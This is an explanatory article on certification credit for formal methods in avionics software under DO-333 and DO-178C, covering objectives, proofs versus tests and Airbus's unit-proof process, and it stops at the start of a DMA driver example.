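# Certification credit for formal methods in avionics software under DO-333

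## What does avionics certification ask for, and what is credit for a formal method?

DO-333 is a supplement to DO-178C, the standard aviation authorities use to approve software on civil aircraft. It sets out when a mathematical proof, or another analysis that covers every possible run of a program, may replace some of the tests as evidence for that approval. The standards bodies RTCA, in the United States, and EUROCAE, in Europe, wrote both documents together. In Europe, DO-178C is numbered ED-12C and DO-333 is numbered ED-216.

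An aircraft design needs a type certificate, which an authority such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issues once the manufacturer has shown that the design meets the airworthiness rules. The equipment on board and its software must meet these rules too. DO-178C is the primary document authorities use to approve that software, according to *The DO-178C/ED-12C Standards Suite*, a booklet from AdaCore, which sells compilers and proof tools to avionics firms.

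### One requirement, from the aircraft to the machine code

DO-178C lets companies organise their work as they like, but it assumes four development steps, each with its own checks. Brown, Delseny and colleagues set out these steps in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context* in May 2010, while helping to draft the supplement. They were describing DO-178B, the edition then in force. The DO-178C diagram reprinted in *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) has the same steps and nearly the same labels.

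In an invented example, a fuel pump must stop before its tank runs dry. The software team receives this system requirement from the engineers responsible for the aircraft's systems.

The team first writes high-level requirements, which state what the complete software must do without regard to its internal structure. One might require the software to command the pump off within a tenth of a second once the measured quantity has stayed below 50 kg for two seconds. Reviewers check that each requirement complies with its parent system requirement and that the two are traceable to each other, so that no system requirement is lost and no software requirement is added without a source. They also check that the target computer can meet the requirement (a computer that reads the fuel gauge once a second could not meet this one). Finally, they check that the requirement is accurate, consistent with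 the others, verifiable, and written to the company's standard, and that its algorithm is correct.

The next step, design, produces a software architecture and low-level requirements detailed enough for a programmer to code from directly. Suppose the architecture has a task that reads the gauge every 50 milliseconds and then calls one function. The low-level requirement for that function could be to add one to a counter if the reading is below 50 kg, set the counter to zero otherwise, and return OFF when the counter reaches 40. Reviewers repeat the same checks against the high-level requirement, and they should find a mistake. Forty readings at 50-millisecond intervals span only 1.95 seconds, so the number should be 41. They may also find a requirement that doesn't trace to any high-level requirement, which DO-178C calls a derived requirement. An example is that the counter stops at 41 instead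 of climbing until it overflows. A person has to judge whether there is a reason for a derived requirement, and Brown and colleagues note that no formal method can settle that. The architecture also needs a check for partitioning integrity, which means that parts of the software that are supposed to be isolated cannot disturb each other.

A programmer then writes the source code, say ten lines of C, and reviewers check it against the low-level requirement, the architecture and the coding standard.

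The products described so far are checked by reviews, which give a qualitative judgement, and analyses, which someone else could repeat with the same result. For the last product, the executable object code, DO-178B offered only testing. This code is the compiled program that runs on the aircraft's computer. Engineers run it to check that it complies with the high-level and low-level requirements and is robust under abnormal conditions. They derive the test cases from the requirements, not from the code. For example, a test checks that the pump keeps running after forty low readings in a row and stops at the forty-first. A robustness test might feed in a negative quantity from a broken sensor.

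The engineers then have to check the verification itself. They show that every requirement has test cases, and they measure structural coverage, which is how much of the program's structure those tests exercised. At the highest software level, the criterion is a demanding one called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). If the tests never reach some branch of the code, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the branch may be something no requirement calls for.

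These checks compare each product with the one before it, but they don't test whether 50 kg was the right threshold. Joyce (2011), in *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C*, a conference talk by a member of the drafting group, stressed that DO-178B covers verification but not validation and "is not a safety standard". Safety requirements come from a separate assessment and arrive with the system requirements, so a program that faithfully implements a bad requirement passes.

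### Objectives, activities and levels

Each check in the fuel pump story corresponds to an objective in DO-178C, meaning a result that the applicant has to show. The FAA circular recognising the standard, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), distinguishes three kinds of guidance in it: objectives, activities for satisfying them, and descriptions of the evidence that they have been satisfied. For example, "the executable object code complies with the low-level requirements" is an objective, and running unit tests on the pump function is an activity.

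The case for formal methods in certification depends on the distinction between an objective and the activity used to meet it. If the objective is what matters, a different activity might meet it just as well. But DO-178B blurred this distinction. Joyce points out that much of the verification guidance, and many of the objectives themselves, referred explicitly to tests, so an applicant with a proof had no obvious way to use it to meet them.

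The software level determines how many objectives apply. The system safety process assigns that level according to the worst effect a software fault could have.

| Software level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives in DO-178C |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 |
| C | Major | 62 |
| D | Minor | 26 |
| E | No safety effect | 0 |

The figure of 66 objectives at Level A, which still circulates and which Joyce gives, is the count for DO-178B.

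A DO-178C software level does not imply a failure rate. Satisfying all 71 objectives does not show that the software fails less than once in a given number of hours, and a safety engineer may not use the level to justify such a figure in the aircraft's reliability calculation. One reason is that software does not wear out. Its faults are design mistakes, present from the first day, and they cause a failure whenever particular inputs and internal states trigger them. The other reason is that measuring the rate by testing would take too long. The customary target for a catastrophic failure condition is around one in a billion flight hours. One computer under test would need about 114,000 years to accumulate that many hours, and a thousand computers would still need more than a century. DO-178C therefore requires evidence of how the team developed the software and how thoroughly it checked each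 product, instead of a measured failure rate, with more evidence at the higher levels.

Whether meeting the objectives makes software safe has to be judged from experience, which has been good. Moy and Ledinot wrote in 2013 that nobody had attributed a fatality to faulty implementation of software requirements since DO-178B appeared in 1992. This claim leaves out accidents in which the requirement itself was wrong, and it does not show which objectives were responsible for the good record. They also wrote that projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on all other development activities. This expense is a large part of why the industry is interested in proofs.

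### What counts as a formal method

The catalogue text of RTCA's *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A* (2011) describes formal methods broadly, as mathematically based techniques for specifying, developing and verifying digital systems. (DO-278A is the companion standard for ground-based air traffic software.) Certification uses a narrower definition. The 2010 draft defined a formal method as a formal analysis carried out on a formal model, and the published text, as Moy and Ledinot quote it, defines it as "a formal model combined with a formal analysis".

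A model is formal if its notation has an unambiguous, mathematically defined syntax and semantics. Source code can qualify if its programming language is precise enough. An analysis is formal only if it is sound, which means that it never reports a property as true when the property may be false. A tool that searches for bugs and finds most of them does not meet this condition, even if it is useful.

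The supplement sorts formal analyses into three families.

Deductive methods prove a property by logical argument, usually with a theorem-proving program. For the pump function, an engineer would write a contract, an idea that goes back to the computer scientist C.A.R. Hoare in 1969. The precondition is what must be true before the call: 0 ≤ c ≤ 41, where c is the counter. The postcondition is what must be true after it: if the reading is below 50, the new counter c′ equals the smaller of c + 1 and 41; otherwise c′ = 0; and the function returns OFF exactly when c′ = 41. The tool then tries to prove that the code satisfies the postcondition for every reading and every c that meets the precondition. One proof covers all these values, while a test covers a single pair. Brown and colleagues concede that building a proof can be hard and sometimes impossible, but checking a finished one by machine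 is usually trivial. Airbus used deductive methods to replace unit tests.

Model checking explores every state that a model can reach and looks for one that violates the property. If it finds one, it produces the sequence of events that leads there, which engineers find very useful for debugging. If the model is too complex, however, the checker runs out of time or memory and gives no answer. The number of states grows quickly with the size of the model. The pump counter has 42 possible values, and a model with ten such independent counters has 42¹⁰ combinations, about 17 quadrillion.

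Abstract interpretation computes a safe over-approximation of everything a program can do, without running it. In the simplest form, the tool tracks only the range of each value. Suppose x lies between 0 and 10, and the program divides by x − x + 1. The divisor is always 1, but the tool computes that x − x lies between −10 and 10, and so that the divisor lies between −9 and 11. Because that range includes 0, the tool raises a false alarm about division by zero. But the true value always lies inside the computed range, so when such a tool raises no alarm, there is no division by zero. Analyses of this kind can also bound the stack memory a program will need and the longest time a task can take.

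### Credit

Certification credit is the authority's acceptance that a piece of evidence satisfies an objective, wholly or in part. The authority grants credit for individual objectives, never for a tool or a proof in itself. In *FTP1037 Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code* (2020), the Forum for Aeronautical Software (FAS), a user group for the standard, describes credit as something claimed against particular tables of objectives in the annexes of DO-333.

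The applicant claims credit in advance, in the Plan for Software Aspects of Certification that every project has. The FAA expects an applicant who uses a supplement to state in this plan which objectives from which document apply to which parts of the software, and how the planned activities will satisfy them all. For the pump function, the applicant might offer a proof as the evidence that the code meets its low-level requirement, and keep tests for the high-level requirement, which involves timing and the real hardware. The supplement allows anything from a small, partial use like this to one where formal analysis is the primary source of evidence for many objectives, but some tests are always needed. The sentence in DO-333 that allows this range appears almost word for word in the 2010 paper by Brown and colleagues, which suggests that the draft changed little on this point before publication.

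A company can use formal methods without seeking certification credit. Joyce mentions formal models that engineers deliberately make unfaithful to the real system, because these still turn up errors. This is good engineering, but it earns no credit. Sources differ on when DO-333 begins to apply. Joyce told his audience that it matters only if formal analysis replaces some testing. Brown and colleagues applied it more broadly, to any plan to use formal analysis in verification. Their reading fits the published text better, since AdaCore describes formal analysis under DO-333 as a possible replacement for reviews and analyses as well as tests. On either reading, DO-333 does not apply to a team that writes its requirements in a formal notation but verifies them conventionally.

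### Why the supplement came about

DO-178B, issued in December 1992, briefly mentioned formal methods as an "alternative method". Applicants could use them, but had to make the whole case for them without criteria to work towards. Joyce reproduces one of the complaints that users sent to RTCA and EUROCAE, which began, "There is no objective criteria for evaluating a formal methods project." Its writer wanted a way to deal with formal methods when they came up, not a recommendation to use them.

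From 2001, a group at Airbus moved proof tools out of research projects and into the teams that write avionics software, and for the A380 the company used proofs in place of some unit tests. Because this departed from DO-178B, Airbus had to work out with the certification authorities how they would authorise it as an alternative method of compliance, as Moy and Ledinot recount in an article co-written with Hervé Delseny of Airbus. Joyce, who was not involved in the project, had heard that it "was not a trivial matter to persuade certification authorities". The A380 showed that a company could get credit for proofs under DO-178B, but companies with less expertise or patience had little reason to try.

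Joyce lists several motives besides the Airbus experience: people were increasingly uncomfortable with the limits of testing as software became more complex, avionics suppliers and tool vendors had invested in formal methods, the methods had succeeded in other industries, and IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, already recognised them.

RTCA and EUROCAE approved a joint committee in December 2004 to revise DO-178B. According to *DO178C ED12C Changes and Improvements* (2012), the revision was meant to proceed "without raising the bar", because the old standard was thought to have struck a fair balance between effort and confidence. The committee first met in March 2005 and assigned formal methods to its Subgroup 6, led by Duncan Brown of the engine-control firm Aero Engine Controls and Kelly Hayhurst of NASA. The roughly two dozen members came from Airbus, Dassault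 Aviation, Rockwell Collins, tool vendors and research institutes, as well as the FAA and EASA, the agencies that would judge applicants' evidence. They followed DO-178's structure almost paragraph by paragraph and wrote down only what changes when an applicant uses formal methods. They also kept its vocabulary, even where specialists in formal methods would find it odd, and tried not to favour any technique. Joyce liked the result but thought this neutrality left some awkward questions open, such as what evidence of soundness an applicant should submit.

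The committee approved the supplement in 2010. RTCA published it on 13 December 2011, the same day as DO-178C, and EUROCAE published it in January 2012. It is 118 pages long, and EUROCAE's *Formal methods supplement to ED-12C and ED-109A* (2012) costs non-members 215 euros.

### Legal standing, and the position in 2026

The authorities recognise DO-333 as one acceptable way to comply with the law, which gives it force although it is not law itself. The FAA first recognised it in AC 20-115C (2013) and did so again in its successor, AC 20-115D (July 2017). The European counterpart is EASA's AMC 20-115D (2017). The two agencies prepared their 2017 texts together over two years, and EASA called them "technically identical".

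Neither text is mandatory. An applicant in Europe may propose another means of compliance, but must show that it gives an equivalent level of software safety and get EASA to approve it for that product. An applicant who chooses the FAA circular must follow it in all applicable respects. Both agencies also say that nobody may use a supplement as a stand-alone document, so applicants must use DO-333 together with DO-178C, which it modifies.

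A company may still use DO-178B processes for new software, including formal methods, if the authority has already evaluated and accepted those processes on an earlier certified project. The earlier software must have been at the same level or higher, the processes must have no known deficiencies and no significant changes, and the company may not declare that the new software satisfies DO-178C. A company whose proofs were accepted before 2011 could therefore continue using them without applying DO-333. Other companies that want to use formal methods need to apply the supplement or negotiate a new agreement with the authority.

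In 2026, the public work programmes listed no revision of DO-333. Another joint committee, SC-240 at RTCA and WG-117 at EUROCAE, is now responsible for the DO-178C family and has absorbed the user forum. RTCA's *Terms of Reference Special Committee (SC) 240 Aviation Software Standards* (2024) gave it two main tasks, writing a new supplement on commercial off-the-shelf and open-source software and reporting on which existing documents need updating. The committee delivered the report as EUROCAE's *Report on plans for deliverables and future work* (2025). EUROCAE has since listed drafts of three revised documents, with target dates of June 2029 for tool qualification and for the supporting information, and June 2030 for model-based development, but no successor to ED-12C or ED-216. In its June 2026 status report, the FAA (2026) tied a planned circular, AC 20-115E, to the supplement on commercial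 and open-source software and also listed no work on formal methods. The two-day course on EUROCAE's *ED-12C Aviation Software Standards* in November 2026 still came with the 2012 edition of ED-216.

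## Which objectives can a proof satisfy, and which still require tests?

DO-333 keeps the verification objectives of DO-178C in the same annex tables, with the prefix FM. Table FM.A-3 covers the high-level requirements, FM.A-4 the low-level requirements and the architecture, FM.A-5 the source code, FM.A-6 the executable object code, and FM.A-7 the verification work itself. Joyce, speaking about the approved draft, thought formal analysis could at least partly satisfy most of these objectives.

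A proof can replace a review more easily than it can replace a test. In *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* (2009), Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, engineers at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory Onera, treat a proof that replaces a review as another means to the same objective. The main difference is that a tool does the work, so the company has to qualify the tool. A proof that replaces a test raises two more problems. First, a test runs the compiled program, while the proof is usually about the source code. Second, the usual measure of whether engineers have tested enough does not apply to a proof.

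### High-level requirements

The first objective in Table FM.A-3 is that the high-level requirements comply with the system requirements. Proving this requires both to be written in a formal notation. Cofer, a member of the drafting group from the avionics maker Rockwell Collins, set the same condition in his conference talk *DO-178C* (2012). If the system requirements are written in prose, reviewers check compliance as before.

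Most of the other objectives concern the high-level requirements alone, so only those need to be formalised. Brown and colleagues examined what formal analysis can show for each objective. Their paper describes the 2010 draft, but later accounts of the published text are similar.

Consistency means that no two requirements conflict. Suppose a second requirement is that the fuel pump must run whenever a certain valve is open. If the valve is open and the tank has been low for two seconds, the two requirements specify opposite commands, and a checking tool can report the conflict. The team has to resolve it before any further analysis, because contradictory premises logically imply every statement, so a tool that started from this pair could prove anything.

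The benefit for accuracy comes from the notation. The phrase "has stayed below 50 kg for two seconds" doesn't specify whether one high reading partway through restarts the two-second count, but a formula must.

Being able to write a requirement in the chosen notation counts as evidence that it is verifiable, just as being able to write a test case for it does. Formal analysis has an advantage with requirements that contain "always" or "never", because a proof may show that a program never does something, which no finite set of tests can show in general.

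Tools can only partly check conformance to standards. A syntax checker can reject a badly formed formula, but a company's standard usually contains rules that a person must check. *Formal Analysis and Verification of Airborne Software Based on DO-333* (2020), a case study of software that processes air pressure and temperature readings, claims only partial satisfaction of this objective because the tool checked only the syntax of the formal model.

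Formal analysis can also check algorithms, if the team has modelled them, and compatibility with the target computer, including response time, if there is a formal description of that computer. AbsInt, which sells analysis tools, points out in *Relation to safety standards* that calculating a response time requires knowing the longest time each task can take.

A proof does not show that the requirements are the right ones, any more than conventional verification does. AdaCore's *Compliance with DO-178C/ED-12C Guidance* states that the company's own proof tool for SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada, "cannot verify that the requirements themselves are correct". This limit is serious because, according to Moy and Ledinot, the errors found in fielded systems tend to be in the requirements and not in the code. They add that formal methods cannot detect every missing requirement. Writing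 requirements formally does help, even before any proof is attempted, because it forces the writer to answer questions that would otherwise wait until coding.

### Low-level requirements and architecture

FM.A-4 repeats the seven objectives of FM.A-3 for the low-level requirements and adds six for the architecture. Compliance is easier to prove than in FM.A-3 because the software team writes both levels of requirements and can formalise both.

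For example, a model checker given the pump design and the high-level requirement would reveal that the design uses a count of 40 instead of 41. It would produce a run of forty low readings in which the pump stops after 1.95 seconds, so finding the mistake would no longer depend on a reviewer's arithmetic.

It would do so only if the engineer had formalised the requirement properly. Read literally, the requirement is that if the quantity has stayed below 50 kg for two seconds, the software commands the pump off within a tenth of a second. A design that counts to 40 satisfies this formula, and so does one that stops the pump at the first low reading. Human readers assume that the pump should keep running until the two seconds are up, but the formula needs a second clause to require that.

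DO-333 therefore adds an objective, numbered FM16 in this table, that the formalisation of requirements is correct. Brown and colleagues explain that the draft required a review or analysis to show that the formal statement conservatively represents the informal requirement, so that anything proved about the first also holds for the second. They warn that this may be difficult when the two are very different. A proof at this level thus replaces the review of the design against the requirement with a review of the formal statement against the informal one.

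Cofer's example was software that manages the windows on a cockpit display. Engineers at Rockwell Collins wrote the high-level requirements in English and translated them into temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. Independent reviewers checked the formulas against the English. The low-level requirements were graphical models in the design tools Simulink and Stateflow. A model checker checked these models against 563 properties, and the work uncovered 98 errors. Cofer suggested that a project like this could claim credit for showing that the low-level requirements comply with the high-level ones, and that the high-level ones are verifiable and conform to standards. Cofer was describing what the supplement would allow, not reporting credit that an authority had granted. The source code, which a tool generated from the models, still went through conventional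 tests.

Derived requirements still need a reviewer. A proof could show that stopping the counter at 41 never changes the command to the pump, but not that there is a good reason to stop it there.

For the architecture, formal analysis is most practical for checking which parts of the program affect which others. AdaCore's example is a procedure that calibrates a probe. Its contract lets it read and change one table of probe data, and the new contents must depend only on the old contents and three parameters. The tool checks the code against this contract. Joyce and Cofer also list partitioning integrity, the isolation of one part of the software from another, among the objectives that formal analysis may satisfy, though neither describes a project that used it for this.

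### Source code

The objectives in FM.A-5 include compliance with the low-level requirements and with the architecture, as well as accuracy and consistency. According to AbsInt, the accuracy and consistency objective includes checking stack usage, worst-case execution time, arithmetic overflow and the use of uninitialized variables.

AdaCore gives the example of a line of code that multiplies x by y, divides by z and stores the result in an array. A reviewer has to check that x, y and z have values, that the array index has a value and lies within the array, that the multiplication does not overflow, that z is not zero, and that the result fits the array's element type. A sound tool makes these checks on every line and reports any that might fail.

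Traceability is harder because it must hold in two directions. A proof that the code satisfies every low-level requirement shows that the programmer has not forgotten any of them, but not that every piece of code is there because of a requirement. Suppose the pump function also increments a fault counter used elsewhere in the program. If the function's contract mentions only the pump command and the low-reading counter, the proof may still succeed.

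The team must show traceability from the code back to the requirements by showing that each output of a development step is necessary to satisfy some input. Joyce counted this among the supplement's more subtle ideas. AdaCore calls traceability "implicit" when the low-level requirements are contracts attached to the code, but its argument covers only the direction from requirement to code. The air data case study marks the traceability of source code as partly satisfied and leaves the direction from code to requirement to review, which fits the supplement better.

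A proof that a function meets its low-level requirements can replace the review of its source code against those requirements. *Formalise to automate* (Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues, 2018), which describes Airbus's newer development process, reports that the company has dropped this review wherever it uses such proofs. The same proof can also support an objective for the compiled program, where it replaces tests.

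### Executable object code

DO-178C has five objectives for the executable object code, listed in the table below, and DO-333 leaves them unchanged.

A team can prove properties of the compiled program in two ways. It can analyze the binary directly, in which case the object code is itself the formal model and the analysis must interpret each instruction as the hardware does. Alternatively, it can prove a property of the source code and then demonstrate property preservation, meaning that the property still holds after compilation. Moy and Ledinot wrote in 2013 that analyzing the binary worked for execution time and stack usage, but that for many other properties, including what a function computes, only starting from the source code was feasible.

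| Objective in FM.A-6 | Can a proof serve? | Route | Testing that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Compliance with high-level requirements | Yes, for requirements written formally | Source code plus property preservation; binary for limits on time and memory | Requirements left in prose, timing on the target, interaction with hardware |
| 2. Robustness with high-level requirements | Yes, for abnormal inputs and run-time errors covered by the model | Mainly source code plus property preservation | Hardware faults, interrupt handling, abnormal cases nobody has formalised |
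| 3. Compliance with low-level requirements | Yes, and Airbus has done it | Source code plus property preservation | Unit tests of functions without a proof |
| 4. Robustness with low-level requirements | Yes, and Airbus has done most of it | Source code plus property preservation | Unit tests of functions without a proof, and faults outside the model |
| 5. Compatibility with the target computer | In part | Binary | Running the program on the real computer |

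**Compliance with high-level requirements.** Moy and Ledinot give the example requirement "the program is never in error state E1". An engineer can write this as a formula in temporal logic, or as a small observer program that watches for the error state, and a tool can then check the source code against it. Size makes this difficult, because a high-level requirement concerns the complete software. Souyris and colleagues wrote in 2009 that no cost-effective industrial technique could prove whole avionics programs in C against their requirements. In 2018, Brahmi and colleagues still considered completely formal development "not quite tractable" for most avionics software. DO-333 permits proofs for this objective, but there is little record of their use. AbsInt has a commercial interest in claiming as many objectives as it can, yet it lists its tools under objectives 3, 4 and 5 of this table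 but not the first two.

**Robustness with high-level requirements** concerns what the program does with inputs outside the normal range, and whether it can suffer a run-time error such as a numeric overflow. Cofer suggests abstract interpretation for this objective, but his slide marks it with a question mark. Dassault Aviation has experimented with proofs in place of robustness tests on integrated flight control software. However, Moy and Ledinot explain that its engineers had never used tests for this check, relying instead on manual analysis because they found that tests would be costly and inconclusive. The Dassault work is therefore better evidence that a proof can support this objective than that it reduces testing.

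**Compliance with low-level requirements.** Proofs have the strongest case here because a low-level requirement usually concerns one function, which is small enough for a proof tool to handle. The contract for the pump function is a typical example. An appendix to DO-333 contains another, in which a function checks that every cell in a zone of flash memory contains the same value. AdaCore rewrote this example in SPARK and listed the seventeen objectives to which the proof contributes. Only two of them, compliance and robustness with low-level requirements, belong to FM.A-6. Another twelve carry the supplement's own FM numbers and cover questions such as whether the method is appropriate, whether the formalisation is correct, and whether the properties still hold after compilation. A company that replaces unit tests with a proof therefore takes on a good deal of other work.

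**Robustness with low-level requirements.** The pump function's contract puts no limit on the reading, so its proof covers all the negative quantities that a robustness test would only sample. According to AdaCore, there is no fundamental difference between normal and abnormal inputs for a proof, as long as the requirements specify what should happen. But the contract assumes that the counter is between 0 and 41. If other code could call the function with a counter of 50, a proof tool would report that it cannot establish the precondition for that call. If a hardware fault changed the counter in memory, the proof would not apply. Airbus has used proofs to replace both normal and robustness unit tests, although Moy and Ledinot exclude run-time errors from this.

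Cofer said only that formal analysis "may be possible" for showing **compatibility with the target computer**. Tools can calculate safe upper limits for stack memory and execution time from the binary, and a team can compare these with what the computer provides. But the timing tool relies on a model of the processor and its memory controller, so its result cannot show that the real computer behaves like the model.

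### Why the object-code table has no objective for formal methods

Tables FM.A-3, FM.A-4 and FM.A-5 contain extra objectives that apply when a team uses formal methods. Table FM.A-6 has no such objectives, even though replacing tests is the most demanding use of formal methods. Someone in the industry asked the DO-178C user group, FAS, about this difference, and FAS answered in topic paper FTP1037 in December 2020.

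It explains that formal methods change how a company must check its own verification, but not what it must show about the executable object code. DO-178C already separates the two, with objectives for the object code in Table A-6 and objectives for checking the tests, such as whether the test procedures are correct, in Table A-7. DO-333 follows this arrangement, so it puts the extra objective, FM-10, in Table FM.A-7. FM-10 requires the formal method to be correctly defined, justified and appropriate. It applies when a team uses formal methods to verify the object code against high-level requirements, low-level requirements or both.

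The answer matters because an applicant who looked only at FM.A-6 might conclude that a proof about object code needs no justification of its method. The numbering can also mislead. In FM.A-5, FM10 is a different objective, that the formal analysis cases and procedures are correct, and the objective about the method is FM13, so an applicant has to cite the table as well as the number. FTP1037 is educational material, not official guidance, but its answer agrees with the list of objectives that AdaCore gives for DO-333's own example.

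### Why some testing always remains

Brown and colleagues wrote that replacing all testing of the object code was "not possible at this time", a remark about the tools of 2010. In the same passage they wrote that testing "will always remain mandatory" and would be the primary means of verifying that code. This stricter position would hold however good the tools became, and it remained in the published supplement. In the supplement's flash memory example, as AdaCore quotes it, "functional tests are always required to establish correctness of the overall system".

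The most lasting reason to keep testing is hardware/software integration. A proof may show that the pump function returns OFF at the right moment, but the pump keeps running if another part of the program sends the command to the wrong electrical output. Finding this kind of mistake requires running the real program on the real computer, and Souyris and colleagues expected DO-178 always to require such tests. AbsInt adds transient hardware faults and incorrect handling of interrupts, the signals that make a processor suspend one task to attend to another, to the errors that call for them. A formal model could include some of these events, but engineers would still have to check that the hardware matches the model.

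Timing raises a similar problem. The pump requirement allows a tenth of a second from the reading to the command, including any time the computer spends on other work. Airbus calculates upper limits on execution time, but Moy and Ledinot report that it still uses integration tests to verify timing and hardware-related properties.

Another reason is that Airbus writes its high-level requirements in ordinary language. A tool cannot prove that a program satisfies a sentence in English or French, so the company tests the integrated software against these requirements. Unlike the hardware, this obstacle is not permanent, because a company could formalise more of its high-level requirements and then prove more. Airbus's newer process already formalises the architecture and the low-level requirements. Brahmi and colleagues report that engineers can now check some properties on individual functions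 that they could previously check only in integration tests. One example is access to volatile variables, whose values can change without any action by the program. As a result, Airbus does less integration testing than before, but still does some.

Some functions are also unsuitable for proof. In the newer Airbus process, engineers choose between proof and testing for each function, and test assembly code and less standard C. AdaCore describes similar cases in SPARK projects, such as functions written in another language and proofs whose last step would take more effort than a test. AbsInt reads DO-333 as requiring test coverage analysis of an entire component if the team uses low-level testing on even one of its functions.

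Formal methods can still reduce the work of the remaining tests. Wiels, Delmas and colleagues (2012), in *Formal Verification of Critical Aerospace Software*, divide testing into choosing the scenarios, running them, and deciding whether the program passed. A tool can generate scenarios from a formal model of the requirements. At Airbus, tools also derive the pass criterion from the formal low-level requirements, so engineers only have to supply the input values. These still count as tests for certification.

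Airbus had another reason for caution, unrelated to the supplement. When the company develops a new aircraft, it often develops the flight control computers and their software almost from scratch at the same time. The large software test campaigns then run on new hardware and, according to Souyris and colleagues, reveal hardware defects too. If proofs replaced most of these tests, engineers might find those defects later. Souyris and colleagues therefore concluded that Airbus would not reduce its testing to integration tests alone, even where proofs made that possible. They give no figures for how many hardware defects the tests find, and the argument is weaker for a software update on a computer that has been in service for years.

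## How did Airbus replace unit tests with proofs?

Airbus engineers used to test each C function largely by hand. Each function's low-level requirement was usually written in informal pseudo-code. A tester interpreted it, chose input values, worked out the expected outputs and ran the function on the target hardware. Colleagues then reviewed the interpretation and the tests. Brahmi and colleagues reported in 2018 that verification accounted for about 70% of the cost of developing the software and that its share was still growing.

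In unit proof, an engineer writes the requirement as a contract, and a tool tries to prove that the code satisfies it. This moves much of the work from testing to design.

### Contracts and weakest preconditions

A contract consists of a precondition and a postcondition, as in the fuel pump example. Bertrand Meyer built contracts into the programming language Eiffel in the mid-1980s, and many other languages have since adopted them.

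*Deploying formal methods* (Randimbivololona, 2004), a conference talk by an Airbus engineer, gives the example of a function that searches an array for a value. Its precondition is "true", so the caller doesn't have to meet any condition. Its postcondition is that the function returns 1 if some element of the array equals the value, and 0 otherwise.

This contract is incomplete, because a function could satisfy the postcondition by writing the value into the first element and returning 1. A contract also has to specify which variables the function may change. ACSL, the notation for C contracts that Airbus's current proof tool reads, has a separate clause for this.

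Hoare's logic of 1969 uses statements of the form {P} S {Q}, which mean that if P is true before the program S runs, and S finishes, then Q is true afterwards. In the 1970s, Edsger Dijkstra turned the logic into a calculation that works backwards from Q through the program, one instruction at a time. The result is the weakest precondition, the least restrictive condition that guarantees Q at the end.

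For an assignment, the rule is substitution. If the instruction is x = e, the weakest precondition is Q with every x replaced by e. Suppose a program adds one to the pump counter and then works out how far the counter is from its limit:

```c
c = c + 1;
margin = 41 - c;
```

The engineer wants margin ≥ 0 at the end. The second line sets margin to 41 − c, so before that line the condition is 41 − c ≥ 0, or c ≤ 41. The first line sets c to c + 1, so before that line the condition is c + 1 ≤ 41, or c ≤ 40.

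The weakest precondition of the program is therefore c ≤ 40. The condition c ≤ 10 would also guarantee the result, but it would exclude 30 safe values. The tool has to prove, without running the program, that the contract's precondition implies c ≤ 40. A formula that the tool must prove is called a proof obligation. If the contract allows 0 ≤ c ≤ 40, the proof succeeds. If it allows 0 ≤ c ≤ 41, as the pump contract does, the proof fails at c = 41 because these two lines never stop the counter at its limit.

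An "if" instruction produces two conditions. The first branch must lead to Q whenever the test is true, and the second must do so whenever it is false. The calculation therefore covers every path through the function.

The phrase "and S finishes" matters because a loop that never ends satisfies any postcondition in this sense, so engineers must show separately that each loop stops. *Applying Formal Proof Techniques to Avionics Software* (Randimbivololona, Souyris and colleagues, 1999), which describes Airbus's first proof tool, attaches the same proviso to its results.

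### Unit proof, step by step

Engineers on older projects wrote contracts in the proof tool's own language. In the newer process, they use an Airbus language called DCSL, which a compiler translates into ACSL. A computer must be able to evaluate every DCSL formula while the program runs. For example, a formula can refer to a finite range of integers but not to all integers. This restriction lets engineers use the same contract for either a proof or a test.

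**Coding the function.** A design tool generates the outline of the source file, and a programmer fills in the C code.

When a function calls others, the tools keep its proof small by replacing each called function with a stub, which has a contract but no code. The stub counts its calls, records the arguments of each one, and returns values that the proof does not fix in advance. An engineer can therefore prove that the calling function makes the right calls in the right order with the right arguments, whatever values the stubs return.

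Stubs can also hide errors in how functions work together. Suppose the pump function passes a quantity in kilograms to a function that takes pounds. Each function can satisfy its own contract, so both proofs succeed. Souyris and colleagues acknowledged in 2009 that unit proof does not catch errors caused by misunderstanding what a called function does. They were working on "integration proof", which would verify a small group of functions together using the real behaviour of the called functions. They did not want to extend it to the whole program because they expected that too many proofs could no longer be completed automatically. The process that Brahmi and colleagues described nine years later still used integration tests at this stage.

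Airbus currently generates proof obligations with WP, a plug-in for the C analysis platform Frama-C, developed at the French research institute CEA List. WP performs the weakest-precondition calculation and produces the obligations for each function. It also checks that the function's contract specifies a behaviour for every possible starting state. Airbus uses this check in its argument for omitting structural coverage.

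WP passes the proof obligations to Alt-Ergo, an automatic solver for formulas about numbers, arrays and similar data. When Alt-Ergo fails to prove a formula, either the code is wrong or the formula is true but too difficult for the solver, and the engineer has to find out which. The first Airbus tool could help by using the unproved remainder of the formula to derive input values that would make the function fail. If the formula is true, the engineer breaks it into simpler pieces in an interactive editor, which saves these steps and repeats them the next time the proof runs.

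The backward calculation cannot step through a loop, because the number of iterations is usually unknown. An engineer therefore supplies a loop invariant, a condition that is true before the first iteration and remains true after each one. For the array search, a suitable invariant is that no element before position i equals the value. This is true at the start because i is 0, so there are no earlier elements. If the element at position i is not the value either, the search moves on by one and the invariant still holds. If i reaches the end of the array, no element equals the value, so 0 is the right answer.

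No algorithm can find a suitable invariant for every loop. Airbus engineers write invariants by hand, with help from a library of several hundred templates. This is easier in avionics code because its loops tend to do simple things, such as initialising or searching an array.

A unit proof depends on WP's assumptions, including that arithmetic does not overflow. Airbus checks for overflow with a separate analyser, Astrée. The proof also applies only to the source code, so for newer projects Airbus has adopted CompCert, a formally verified compiler, to extend the result to the executable object code.

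### A worked example: the status of a data transfer

Brahmi and colleagues published one example in full, a function in a direct memory access (DMA) driver that checks whether a transfer has finished. DMA uses dedicated hardware to move blocks of data so that the processor doesn't have to copy them.

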